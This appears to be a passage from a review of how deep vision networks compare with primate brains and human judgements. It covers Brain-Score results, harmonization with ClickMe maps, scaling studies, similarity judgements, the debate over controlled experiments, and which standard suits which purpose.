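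Early Brain-Score data showed that ImageNet accuracy was an imperfect guide to how brain-like a network is. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) cites the first results, from 2018, as evidence that higher accuracy does not necessarily make a network more brain-like. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, mention an early analysis in which accuracy correlated with the prediction of IT responses at 0.92 overall, but less strongly among the best networks.

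### The reversal near 70% accuracy

By 2025 Brain-Score covered many more networks. Linsley and colleagues report that networks' match to IT rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. The match declined among more accurate networks.

Anyone can submit a model to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, and how the model was trained may be unknown. Linsley and colleagues therefore ran a separate analysis on several hundred networks from TIMM, a public library in which every model's final training was on ImageNet. They scored accuracy with Shankar and colleagues' multi-label test, which has results for five people. The accuracy of 111 networks (30%) fell within the human confidence interval, and four (1%), all from the EVA family, scored above it. As accuracy increased, the match to IT again rose and then fell.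 EVA-02, released in 2023, predicted IT neurons about as well as MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

In the recordings used in the 2023 study, two monkeys each saw 14 photographs, a different set for each animal. The researchers moved the point on which the monkey fixed its gaze, so that the neurons responded to one part of the photograph after another, and mapped which parts drove the neurons most. Linsley and colleagues then tested how well 135 networks predicted the maps. A version of ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet did as well as a ResNet with 84.9%. Neither training without labels nor training to resist adversarial examples improved the predictions. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to some other objects and to things that usually accompany faces, while the ResNet's best-fitting units responded strongly to backgrounds.

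Both papers trace the decline along a frontier, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural match. Beyond the network with the best match, the frontier can only slope down, because no more accurate network has a better match. It would slope down even if the two scores were unrelated among accurate networks. Comparisons between individual networks are better evidence, but they show only that an extra ten points of accuracy can bring no improvement in the match, not that accuracy makes the match worse.

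The recordings also limit the conclusion. They used twenty-eight photographs, a small sample of what monkeys see, and came from regions the researchers had located by their response to faces. ImageNet has no class for faces, so training on it does little directly to make a network represent them well.

Linsley and colleagues also looked for design choices that could explain the match. Among the less accurate TIMM networks, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data explained it. Among the more accurate ones, nothing they tested did, including size, architecture and training data. They take this as a sign that the methods behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to primate vision. But the more accurate networks also differ less in accuracy, which makes any remaining relation harder to detect.

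### ClickMe maps and harmonization

Linsley and colleagues think the decline occurs because accurate networks have learned to use features that primates do not. To test this, they needed a record of which features people use, so they built ClickMe, an online game in which a player teaches a "student", actually a neural network, to recognise an object by marking the parts of a photograph that identify it. Different players marked similar parts. People also recognised objects more easily from these parts than from parts that merely stand out visually.

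The researchers then correlated these maps, image by image, with maps of the pixels to which each network was most sensitive. The closest match came from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, whose maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. More accurate networks matched people's maps much less well. The comparison is indirect, because players mark what they believe will help a student, which may differ from what they use themselves.

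Harmonization is a training method that pushes networks towards the features people mark. It adds a term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = classification error + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − Hᵢ‖

Here H is the human map of an image and M is the network's sensitivity map. The index i runs over several versions of both maps, from fine to coarse, so the network has to match people on the general region as well as the detail. Before comparing the maps, the method puts them on the same scale and sets values below average to zero. The number λ sets how much the maps count relative to getting the label right. ClickMe had maps for about 200,000 ImageNet images, and the networks learned from the other training images in the ordinary way. (The full formula also has a standard penalty on large weights.)

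In the 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues harmonized six networks of standard designs, including VGG16 and a ResNet. In all three sets of recordings from the two monkeys, these networks predicted the neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network did. The maps came from people and the neurons from monkeys, so the networks could not have improved by learning the recordings themselves. This result is better evidence than the decline alone, because the study changed what networks learn instead of comparing networks that already differ in many ways. It suggests that ordinary networks matched the neurons poorly mostly because of their training, and much less because of their architecture. The evidence still comes from the same 28 photographs.

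### A plateau in one study and a slow rise in another

Public networks differ in design, training data and training method at the same time, so it is hard to know why one matches the brain better than another. Gokce and Schrimpf instead trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the architecture, size and number of training images. The training sets ranged from one image per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, an image collection with 565 categories chosen to reflect the objects people commonly deal with.

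They measured behaviour separately from neural activity. For 240 images, they compared which categories a network confused with which, and how strongly, with the confusions that primates showed. The two kinds of match followed different curves. If C is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, then approximately

behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

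The first curve approaches a perfect score of 1, and the second levels off at 0.48. The table shows what they imply.

| Operations used in training | Behavioural match | Neural match |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 10³² | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scaling up current methods might be enough to match primate recognition behaviour, but not the brain. The claim about behaviour depends on a long extrapolation. By these curves, raising the behavioural match from 0.47 to 0.90 would take about a trillion times as much computing, and they caution that the curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

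The behavioural match also rose closely with classification accuracy, whereas in the studies of error consistency, more accurate models' errors were often no more human-like. The range of networks compared probably explains much of the difference. A network trained on one image per category confuses nearly everything, so almost any further training will make its confusions more like a primate's. The studies of error consistency mostly compared networks that were already competent.

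In 2026 Gokce and colleagues extended the analysis of neural match to eight sets of recordings, made with electrodes in monkeys and with brain scans and scalp sensors in people. More accurate networks matched the recordings better in all 84 brain regions and sensor groups. The relation was stronger in later visual areas. In one set of monkey recordings, the correlation between accuracy and match was 0.62 for V1, 0.78 for V4 and 0.82 for IT. Gains became smaller as accuracy rose, but the correlation was still 0.67 among the 142 ImageNet-trained networks with at least 40% accuracy.

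This result does not rule out a reversal at 70%, because the correlation over the whole range would still be positive if the match rose steeply between 40% and 70% and then fell slightly. Testing for a reversal would require analysing the networks above 70% separately, preferably with the same recordings that Linsley and colleagues used. In the studies so far, accuracy is a useful guide to neural match among weak networks but a poor one among strong networks. The results differ on whether the match of the strongest networks is slowly rising, flat or falling.

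Gokce and colleagues also found a way to improve the match that lowers accuracy. They continued training a vision transformer on ImageNet together with brain recordings. Its average match rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks also matched better and became less accurate. The match was substantially lower when the researchers shuffled the recordings so that they were paired with the wrong images, so the networks had learned something from the real pairing. However, the gain is very small. Leaving the networks unchanged and replacing the linear map with a more flexible one that shares information between subjects raised the average score across six datasets from 0.516 to 0.527.

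### What a good linear fit can show

Suppose a neuron gives 10 spikes when a face-shaped outline is in view and 2 otherwise, and a network has a unit that is 1 when it detects the texture of skin and 0 otherwise. Because faces in ordinary photographs have skin, the map "2 + 8 × unit" would predict the neuron perfectly on new photographs, even though the neuron responds to shape and the unit to texture. The difference would show only with an unusual image, such as an ink drawing of a face, for which the neuron would give 10 spikes and the map would predict 2.

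A linear fit therefore shows that a layer contains enough information to calculate the neuron's responses to images of the kind tested. It does not show that the network uses this information to classify, or that it derives the information from the same features as the neuron. Some of the information does not depend on learning to recognise objects, since Gokce and Schrimpf found that fully convolutional networks, such as ResNets, already had a high neural match before any training.

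Researchers can also skip classification and train networks directly on brain activity. Linsley and colleagues recount that in Yamins and colleagues' early work, a network trained to classify images predicted activity in IT better than one trained on the neural responses, which made classification seem essential. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that networks trained only on brain activity, using a much larger set of scans, predicted several areas of human visual cortex about as well as the best networks trained on tasks. The correspondence between the order of layers and the order of visual areas also seems unnecessary for good predictions. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks to predict activity in areas V1 to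 V4 and found that a network can do this well without arranging its features in that order.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) show in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that a good score for predicting brain activity does little to narrow down the candidate models of the brain. They tested 47 models against brain scans of ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video without labels, had the best average score. But in most brain areas, several very different models scored within its margin of error, including CLIP and a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes. With linear maps, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

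Höfling and colleagues then added a stricter test. They measured how well one area in one person's brain, such as V1, matched every visual area in another person's brain, which gave a profile of high and low scores. They then compared the shape of this profile with that of the network layer that best matched the area. The profiles were very similar from person to person, but no model's profiles were as similar to the brain's. V-JEPA 2 did poorly in most areas despite its high scores. With linear maps, it predicted V1 and much later areas about equally well, whereas a good model of V1 should be worse at predicting areas that respond to more complex features.

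The profile test rules out many models that ordinary scores cannot distinguish. It is still a test of correlation, so a model could reproduce the profile without sharing the brain's mechanism. Harmonization helps address this limit by changing which features a network uses. If training a network to favour the features people use improves its match to the brain, it is more likely that the earlier mismatch was due to its features.

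### Human judgements of similarity

Researchers can also compare models with people on which things they judge to be alike. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a spoon, a banana and a tiger, many people would probably pick the tiger, but if a fork replaces the tiger, the banana becomes the odd one out. The task has no ground truth, so researchers can score a model only against people's answers.

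Psychologists have collected about 4.7 million of these judgements. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, describe how earlier researchers used them to give every object a score on 66 dimensions, such as how metallic or how artificial it is. If wᵢ is the list of scores for object i, the similarity of two objects is the product wᵢ · wⱼ, which is large when both score highly on the same dimensions. The probability that people see i and j as the most similar pair, and so reject k, is

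exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) / [exp(wᵢ · wⱼ) + exp(wᵢ · wₖ) + exp(wⱼ · wₖ)]

People often disagree on this task. The human ceiling is about 68.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

E and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which found that a network's size and architecture had almost no effect on how well it matched people's responses. The training data and training objective mattered much more.

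*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about accuracy with different data. The study used people's ratings of how similar 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs look, how similar the objects named by 3,000 pairs of words look, and how typical a photograph is of its category. It also used response times, since people take longer to tell two images apart when they are alike. For each of 26 networks, the researchers calculated how similar each layer's activity was for the two images in a pair, and compared this with the human data.

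GoogLeNet did best across all the data, although its ImageNet accuracy was only 66.3% and several of the other networks had accuracies between 75% and 80%. One of its layers had a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings of image pairs, and no layer of any other network did better. Günther and colleagues speculate that ImageNet's scoring may be responsible. It penalizes a network as much for calling a spotted salamander a European fire salamander as for calling it a toaster, so training may reward attention to small distinguishing details over the general resemblance that people notice.

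The newest of these networks dates from 2019 and none was a vision transformer or a vision-language model, so the study does not show whether the finding holds for current models. The response times add little evidence, because no layer's correlation with them exceeded about 0.23 in size. But the comparison was not biased against the newer networks, because each network was represented by its best layer and many of the newer ones have far more layers than GoogLeNet, which gave them more chances to do well.

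Recent models do better at matching human judgements that go beyond appearance. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models, many of which accept images, on 258 psychological experiments about common-sense reasoning, such as deciding who is to blame for an accident. Larger and newer models matched people's average answers better. In the experiments with images, the best model explained 58% of the variation in people's answers, while the answers from one half of the participants explained 95% of the variation in the other half's. These results show that a general increase in ability can bring a closer match to human judgement. They do not contradict Günther and colleagues, because the experiments involve much more than recognising objects.

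### Training models on similarity judgements

Researchers can train models directly to make human-like similarity judgements if accuracy does not produce them. In 2025 Muttenthaler and colleagues published AligNet, a method that transfers human similarity judgements into vision models. According to E and colleagues, it gave the models' representations a more human-like hierarchy of concepts.

E and colleagues applied the idea to Qwen3-VL, a family of vision-language models, and tried to teach them reasons as well as choices:

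1. For each odd-one-out judgement, they removed the 66 dimensions one at a time from the formula above, and noted which removal changed the probability of the human choice most.
2. They gave that dimension to a language model, which wrote a short explanation of the choice based on it.
3. They trained Qwen3-VL to produce the explanation and then the choice.

The training set had 80,000 such examples, mixed with 228,000 ordinary ones, such as image captions, to stop the models from losing other abilities. The first three columns of figures in the table show agreement with people's choices on new odd-one-out questions. The last two show accuracy, before and after training, on two standard benchmarks. MMMU consists of expert-level questions about images, and MMBench tests a range of visual abilities. All figures are percentages.

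| Model size (parameters) | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After training | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 41.5 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 → 51.6 | 83.0 → 81.4 |
| 8 billion | 40.5 | 52.3 | 57.0 | 50.7 → 54.2 | 83.9 → 83.9 |
| 30 billion | 37.1 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 53.2 → 57.6 | 87.4 → 83.9 |

Before training, the largest model was the most accurate on both benchmarks, but when it had to answer immediately, it agreed with people least and was only slightly better than guessing. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, and the order changed when the models reasoned first. Asking for reasoning raised agreement by 12 to 18 points, and training added 1 to 5 more. All three trained models remained more than 11 points below the human ceiling.

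Training on human judgements had no consistent effect on the ordinary benchmarks. MMMU scores rose by 3 to 4 points, and MMBench scores fell by up to 3.6. Either change could be due partly to the 228,000 ordinary examples, so isolating the effect of the judgements would require a comparison with models trained on those examples alone.

E and colleagues also report that a trained model's internal activity became more similar to brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Their maps of this change cannot show where similarity decreased, because the researchers replaced every negative value with one just above zero. They say the negative values were tiny and came from computational noise.

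The explanations are weaker evidence of human-like reasoning than the choices are, because nobody asked the participants why they had rejected an object. The main dimension comes from a statistical model of their choices, and a language model wrote the reason afterwards. A different test also suggests that knowing the dimension is not enough to match people's choices. When E and colleagues told the untrained 4-billion-parameter model which dimension to use, its agreement with people fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. As with brain recordings, a close match to people's choices need not identify the right model, a problem that *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examines for models fitted to human behaviour. A model could reject the tiger because it is alive, because it is dangerous or because it has stripes, and the choice would be the same.

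## Whether a model should match the labels or match people

Whether it matters that a network makes the right choice for the wrong reason depends on what the network is for. Wichmann and Geirhos distinguish tools, which are a means to an end, from models, which express a theory and interest scientists in their own right. A network that tracks an animal's movements in a video is a tool, and a biologist using it only needs the positions to be correct. If someone proposes a similar network as an account of how people see, it should also make mistakes where people make them.

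Engineers usually want to build tools that make fewer errors than people do. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a guide to comparing people with algorithms, treats human results as "a baseline against which algorithm performance may be evaluated". Chandran and colleagues (2023) take the scientist's view in *Psychophysics may be the game-changer for deep neural networks*. They argue that a good model of the brain should give responses that are indistinguishable from a person's, even if another model is more accurate.

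The engineer's standard works best when the truth does not depend on human judgement, but for some ImageNet images it does. For example, no measurement can determine when dough becomes a bagel, so a model that disagrees with most people about whether an image shows dough or a bagel has not corrected a human error.

Engineers also have a practical reason to study people, who cope with situations that test images leave out. Wichmann and Geirhos describe an experiment with eight networks that recognised 70% to 80% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When the objects appeared from slightly unusual angles, most networks recognised fewer than 20% and the best fewer than 50%, although the published examples are easy for people. The experimenters had searched for angles that would make networks fail, so these figures exaggerate how often a network would fail in normal use, but they show a weakness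 that ImageNet accuracy had not revealed.

The scientist's standard also needs limits. Some human errors are slips of the hand or lapses of attention, and a theory of object recognition need not reproduce them. Superhuman accuracy does not disqualify a model either. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) concludes that networks outperform people only in narrow tasks with plenty of training data, and that making such networks more human-like is still worthwhile. Blurring OpenCLIP's images made an overly accurate model more human-like by giving it a human limitation. The limitation becomes part of the explanation and needs its own evidence, which for the blurring came from separate measurements of how well people see fine detail.

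### The case for controlled experiments

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue that controlled experiments should decide which models are good accounts of vision, and that researchers have relied instead on what they call prediction-based experiments. In a prediction-based experiment, researchers show a model and people (or monkeys) many varied images and score how well the model predicts the responses overall. In a controlled experiment, they change one property of the images and check whether the model's responses change as people's do.

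Their main reason is that one system can predict another without working like it. They borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but has none of its gears. To show that networks can classify images differently from people, some of the same researchers had added a pixel to photographs at a position that depended on the category. The networks learned to classify by the pixel and ignored the object, even when people could hardly see the pixel.

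A follow-up study tested whether a network like this could still score well when compared with a brain. It used representational similarity analysis, in which researchers measure how different each system's responses are to every pair of images, then correlate the two lists of differences. Suppose a monkey's neurons respond similarly to cats and dogs but differently to cars. If the pixels added to cat and dog images are close together, and those added to car images are far from them, a network that responds only to the added pixels may show the same pattern.

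As Bowers and colleagues feared, a network that classified images by suitably placed patches of pixels matched recordings from monkeys' IT cortex as well as networks trained on ImageNet and then on unaltered photographs did. The match was worse when the patches were placed elsewhere.

The result shows that a model can score highly by using features no primate would use, and that one cannot tell from the score when this has happened. It does not show that published scores arose in the same way, because the experimenters arranged the patches to produce a match.

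Averaging can also hide differences between a model and people. Suppose people recognise 90% of photographs and 86% of line drawings, while a model recognises 98% and 78%. Both average 88%, but the model loses 20 points when colour and texture are removed, while people lose only 4. Bowers and colleagues object that Brain-Score averages in this way over conditions that experimenters, including Geirhos and colleagues, had deliberately kept separate. A low score gives little guidance on how to improve a model, whereas a 20-point loss on line drawings suggests working on its use of shape.

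The rankings also varied between datasets. Brain-Score had two tests of how well models predict activity in V1, and models' scores on the two correlated at only 0.42. One version of the small network MobileNet scored 0.783 on the first, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on the second, where more than 110 models did better.

Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks explain almost none of psychology's findings, and so are poor models of human object recognition despite their high scores.

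### Replies from the modellers

One of the commentaries published with the article, *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023), is by a group that includes developers of Brain-Score. They reply that Bowers and colleagues criticise networks without offering a better model. They insist that a model of vision must be "image-computable", meaning that it can take any image as input and produce a response. Theories built around one illusion or a few simple shapes cover almost none of the images people might see, and they doubt that such theories can be combined into a general account.

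DiCarlo and colleagues also began turning the experiments that Bowers and colleagues cite into Brain-Score tests. In the first test, based on a study of how people use the arrangement of an object's parts, some networks came within the range of human results. In their response to the commentaries, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues point out that all four networks in the original study had failed, including a vision transformer. Both can be right if DiCarlo and colleagues tested different models, but their commentary does not say which ones they tested. Other experiments were harder to convert because two had no human data and three measured things such as reaction times, which networks had no standard way to predict.

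In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that neural networks are a language in which researchers can state many different theories. A network can in principle implement any mechanism, so the failure of particular networks does not refute networks in general. Bowers and colleagues reply that nobody had claimed otherwise. Treating networks as a language also limits the modellers' own claims, because it implies that a good score supports the network that achieved it but gives little support to networks as a class.

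Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, agree with many of the criticisms but call any difference between people and networks "a snapshot in time". They note that networks once handled distorted images poorly and relied on texture, but that by 2023 some matched people on many distortions or preferred shape about as strongly as people do. Later results partly support them. By 2026, the best general-purpose models made errors on silhouettes that agreed with people's about as closely as people's errors agreed with one another's, though the test was small. But progress on one measure did not guarantee progress on others, and the match to the brain no longer clearly improved among the most accurate networks.

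In their original article, Bowers and colleagues listed further work on neural networks first among four approaches worth pursuing. They point this out in their response to correct several commentators who thought they wanted to abandon neural networks. The two sides do disagree about which other models deserve attention. JIM, a network from 1992, recognises simple line drawings by their parts and how the parts fit together, and it reproduces several findings about human vision. It cannot process photographs, so Brain-Score cannot test it. Bowers and colleagues consider the ability to process photographs "a perk, not a barrier to entry".

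Wichmann and colleagues value this ability because it makes a model easier to refute. Any photograph can test a model that accepts all photographs, but most photographs can't test JIM. This is a good reason to want image-computable models in the long run. It doesn't justify ignoring what JIM explains now, because a theory of how people combine parts can be correct before anyone knows how to extract those parts from a photograph.

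Wichmann and colleagues also hold that "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted", and that a prediction without an explanation does not help us understand vision. Bowers and colleagues reply that controlled experiments test predictions too. The difference is that the researcher chose the manipulation to test a hypothesis, so the result counts for or against that hypothesis.

Controlled experiments can also mislead. De Vries, Flachot and colleagues (2023) warn in *A deep new look at color* that changing one feature at a time tends to create situations unlike everyday vision. People recognise line drawings quickly, but they may still use colour when they look for a cat curled up on a couch. Burgert and colleagues made a similar criticism of cue-conflict images.

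Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) argue in *For human-like models, train on human-like tasks* that the problem is what researchers train networks to do. Networks can memorise even randomly shuffled ImageNet labels, so they will learn whatever a task rewards. Texture may be enough to label a chair, but sitting on it requires knowing its shape and position. Hermann and colleagues therefore expect existing kinds of network to see more as people do if they learn by moving around and handling objects. This hypothesis had some early support. If it is right, the failures of ImageNet-trained networks are weak evidence about what networks could do with other training.

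Bowers and colleagues have the better argument on the narrower question of evidence. A good average score cannot show that a model uses the features people use, and none of these replies shows otherwise. The replies are stronger on what to do next, since a shared, public set of tests can include controlled experiments. Bowers and colleagues were already building such a set, MindSet, which tests networks on findings from psychology.

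### Performance, competence and fair tests

A controlled experiment can also be unfair to one side. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020) applies an old distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a person or system is capable of, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of people who know how to read but cannot read a text because their view is blocked. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises Firestone's concern that differences in how experimenters give tasks to people and machines may look like differences in ability. It also cites work showing that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

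Firestone suggests giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Blurring a model's images gives it a human limit. Zhou and Firestone's experiments gave people a machine limit by making them choose from a network's labels. People using their own words would never call a patch of static a robin, but the network must always choose a class and has no label for static.

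Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that in one case a fairer test removed a reported difference between people and networks. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. Cropping slightly more made people's recognition drop sharply but barely changed networks' performance, which suggested that people depend on a few crucial features and networks do not. But those researchers had chosen the crops using people's responses. When Funke and colleagues chose crops using a network's own responses, the network's performance also dropped sharply.

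Funke and colleagues also warn against judging what a task requires by how it feels to people. They tested networks without feedback on visual puzzles that people may seem to need feedback between brain areas to solve, and found that feedback might not be necessary. A network's success shows only that its mechanism is sufficient for the task, and people may use a different one.

The same features of a test can produce a false claim of superiority or a false claim of difference:

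| Feature of the test | Could make a model look superior | Could make a model look different |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | People get 200 milliseconds, while a model may reason at length | People miss details in a glimpse that the model has |
| Answer options | A person does not know that "Kelpie" is on the list | A network has to choose among 1,000 classes and a person among 16 |
| Training | The model has learned ImageNet's labelling habits | The person has seen drawings all their life and the network only photographs |
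| Choice of images | Many images show breeds of dog that few people know | Researchers picked images that networks get wrong |

Karpathy's 5.1% error rate illustrates the first column because it mostly reflects his unfamiliarity with ImageNet's categories. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that people get tired and cannot set aside what they already know, whereas an algorithm can repeat a task indefinitely.

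Whether a comparison between people and a model is fair also depends on the claim being tested. Wichmann and Geirhos show people each image briefly and ask for a quick response because they want to study rapid recognition. These limits suit a comparison with a network that processes an image in a single pass. With the same limits, an experiment would be a poor test of whether a model identifies birds better than an ornithologist, who would normally look for longer.

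Some differences between networks and people will probably remain in a fair test. Researchers can calculate which tiny change to an image will fool a network, but they have no such method for a person, so it is unsurprising that adversarial examples in the strict sense are known only for networks. Wichmann and Geirhos nevertheless predict that none exist for people. They made ResNet-50 classify a photograph of bananas as a crocodile by changing each pixel by at most 1% of the full brightness range. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change so small could make a person do the same. A single convincing counterexample would refute the conjecture, but failing to find one would not prove it.

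When a favourite model fails, a researcher can always claim that it has the competence and blame the test. That claim is credible only if the researcher predicts which change to the procedure would remove the failure, and the change then does so, as it did for Funke and colleagues' crops.

### The spread of human answers as a target

A middle position is to train and score models on how people's answers are divided. In 2019 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 human answers, about 50 for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 small test images. If 30 of 50 people say "cat" and 20 say "dog", the target for that image is 60% cat and 40% dog.

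The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, which training tries to reduce:

loss = −Σₖ pₖ ln qₖ

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose class k, and qₖ is the probability the model gives it. With an ordinary label, one pₖ is 1 and the others are 0. Compare two models on the image that divides people 60 to 40:

| Model's probabilities | Loss with the single label "cat" | Loss with the human spread |
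|---|---|---|
| 99% cat, 1% dog | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 60% cat, 40% dog | 0.51 | 0.67 |

Suppose an image is labeled "cat", but people disagree about what it shows. Two models answer "cat", one with high confidence and the other with probabilities close to the spread of human answers. If we score their probabilities, the confident model does better against the single label but worse against the human answers. Top-1 accuracy can't tell the models apart because it counts only their top answer.

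Peterson and colleagues found that standard networks did not show human-like uncertainty, but networks trained on human answers came closer to it. Those networks also performed better on images unlike their training images and were more robust to adversarial changes.

Collecting 50 answers per image is expensive. In 2022 Katherine Collins and colleagues asked each annotator to give probabilities for different answers instead of choosing one. Models trained on these probabilities learned about as well with far fewer annotators, though each judgement took longer.

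The spread suits images like the bagel, where people disagree about how to use a word, but it is less suitable where people lack knowledge. If 90% of people call a coucal a crow, a model that learns from their answers will give the right species a low probability. The spread also combines different kinds of disagreement. People may split 60–40 because everyone is unsure, because two groups use the words differently, or because some people clicked carelessly. A model can reproduce the split for none of these reasons, so matching the spread is still evidence only that its answers resemble people's, not that it uses the same strategy.

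### Four test cases

When two identical grey squares are printed on a page, one on a black background and one on a white, most people see the square on black as lighter. A tool for checking printed colours should give both squares the same value, while a model of human vision should reproduce the difference people see. Bowers and colleagues point out that illusions arise from the same mechanisms that let people judge the real properties of objects. For example, comparing a surface with its surroundings helps people recognise a grey object in both sunlight and shade.

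Some illusions fool networks too. Chandran and colleagues cite a study in which CNNs trained on simple visual tasks were fooled by illusions of brightness and colour. Bowers and colleagues describe another, on how glossy a surface looks, in which networks that learned from images alone made human-like misjudgements but networks trained with the correct answers did not. Training with the correct answers therefore produced a worse model of people in that experiment. Sharing an illusion doesn't prove that networks and people share a mechanism. The evidence would be stronger if gradually changing the background made the illusion grow and shrink for the network as it does for people.

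Suppose biopsies show that 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a radiologist spots it on 85 of their scans. A model that copied the radiologist perfectly would miss the same 15 patients, while one trained on the biopsy results might find some of them. Its disagreement with the radiologist would then be its main advantage. Linsley and colleagues accept that the unfamiliar strategies of accurate networks may be very valuable for medical images, even if they are less useful for understanding brains.

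Even here, the labels depend partly on people. Doctors mostly order biopsies when a scan or symptom looks suspicious, so a cancer that nobody suspected may enter the data as a healthy case. Following patients for several years would catch many of these cancers. A model can also score well by detecting which hospital's scanner made the image, if one hospital treats sicker patients. Engineers can test for this by hiding the scanner's marks and checking whether the model's answers change, which is the kind of controlled experiment Bowers and colleagues recommend.

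A designer may want to use a model in place of human viewers to find out whether readers will confuse two shades of blue in a chart. A model that can always tell the shades apart is accurate but useless for this purpose. The model needs to reproduce the audience's answers, including their mistakes, and preferably how many people make each mistake. Athreya and Malladi found that models' rankings on four tasks, including choosing the odd colour out and recognising silhouettes, agreed only weakly, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. A model that resembles people when it names silhouettes may therefore predict poorly which colours they will group together, so the designer needs to test it on the specific judgement readers will make.

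Suppose a person and a model work as a team. Each is right on 90 of 100 images, and someone has to choose between their answers whenever only one is right. The table shows the team's accuracy.

| Errors in common | Only one right | Choosing at random | Choosing correctly 80% of the time | Always choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| 1 | 18 | 90% | 95.4% | 99% |
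| 5 | 10 | 90% | 93% | 95% |
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Combining answers from people and networks that make different errors can improve accuracy, but only if something indicates which answer to trust. In 2022 Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people and CNNs classify the same difficult images, then combined their answers with a statistical model that accounted for each one's confidence. A person and a network together could do better than two people or two networks, even if one of the pair was less accurate. How large the accuracy gap could be before this advantage disappeared depended on how closely the person's and the network's confidence were correlated. Asking people how sure they were improved the results further.

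Human-like errors may have a different benefit, because people can anticipate them. A user who knows that huskies look like wolves will be careful with an answer of "wolf", but nobody would expect a model to label a glass goose "web site". Once an error has happened, though, a strange one is easier to notice than a plausible one, at least if the user can see the picture clearly. Human-like errors are therefore most useful when a user must decide in advance which cases to give the model, and less useful when the user checks every answer.

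Users can also learn to expect a model's errors through experience, even errors that no person would make. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate version of an AI system can make a human-AI team perform worse if it introduces errors in cases where users had learned to trust the old version. Users in this situation benefit from consistency, which a model can have without resembling a person.

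### Which standard fits which purpose

Wichmann and Geirhos write that the same model can be both "great and poor", depending on the purpose. For the purposes considered here, the standards would be roughly as follows:

| Purpose | What the model should match | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identify what is there | The truth, established without relying on the image where possible | Accuracy on images like those in use, with checks for shortcuts |
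| Explain human vision | People's answers, errors and illusions | Responses to controlled changes, compared with how people respond |
| Stand in for viewers | The spread of answers in the intended audience | Agreement with that audience on the same task |
| Assist a person | The truth, with errors that differ from the person's | Accuracy of the person and model together |

These purposes do not always conflict. When people are right, their answer is also the correct one, and Peterson and colleagues' networks became more robust by learning from people. The purposes must conflict where people are predictably wrong. If 70% of viewers misjudge an image, a model that always gives the correct answer can agree with at most 30% of them. Training can also involve a trade-off. Gokce and colleagues' networks lost accuracy when they learned from brain recordings, and Hermann and colleagues cite evidence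 of a similar trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and a preference for shape.

A scientist wants a model of human vision to have high error consistency (κ) with people, but someone who uses a model as an assistant wants low consistency, because a model with high κ will often fail when its user does.

Some systems have to match both the labels and human perception. Software that checks charts before publication should detect that two bars have the same height and predict that a slanted background will make one look taller. A single answer to "which bar is taller?" can't convey both facts. The designers could have the software report separately what the chart contains and what readers will see, then score the first answer against measurements and the second against people's judgments.
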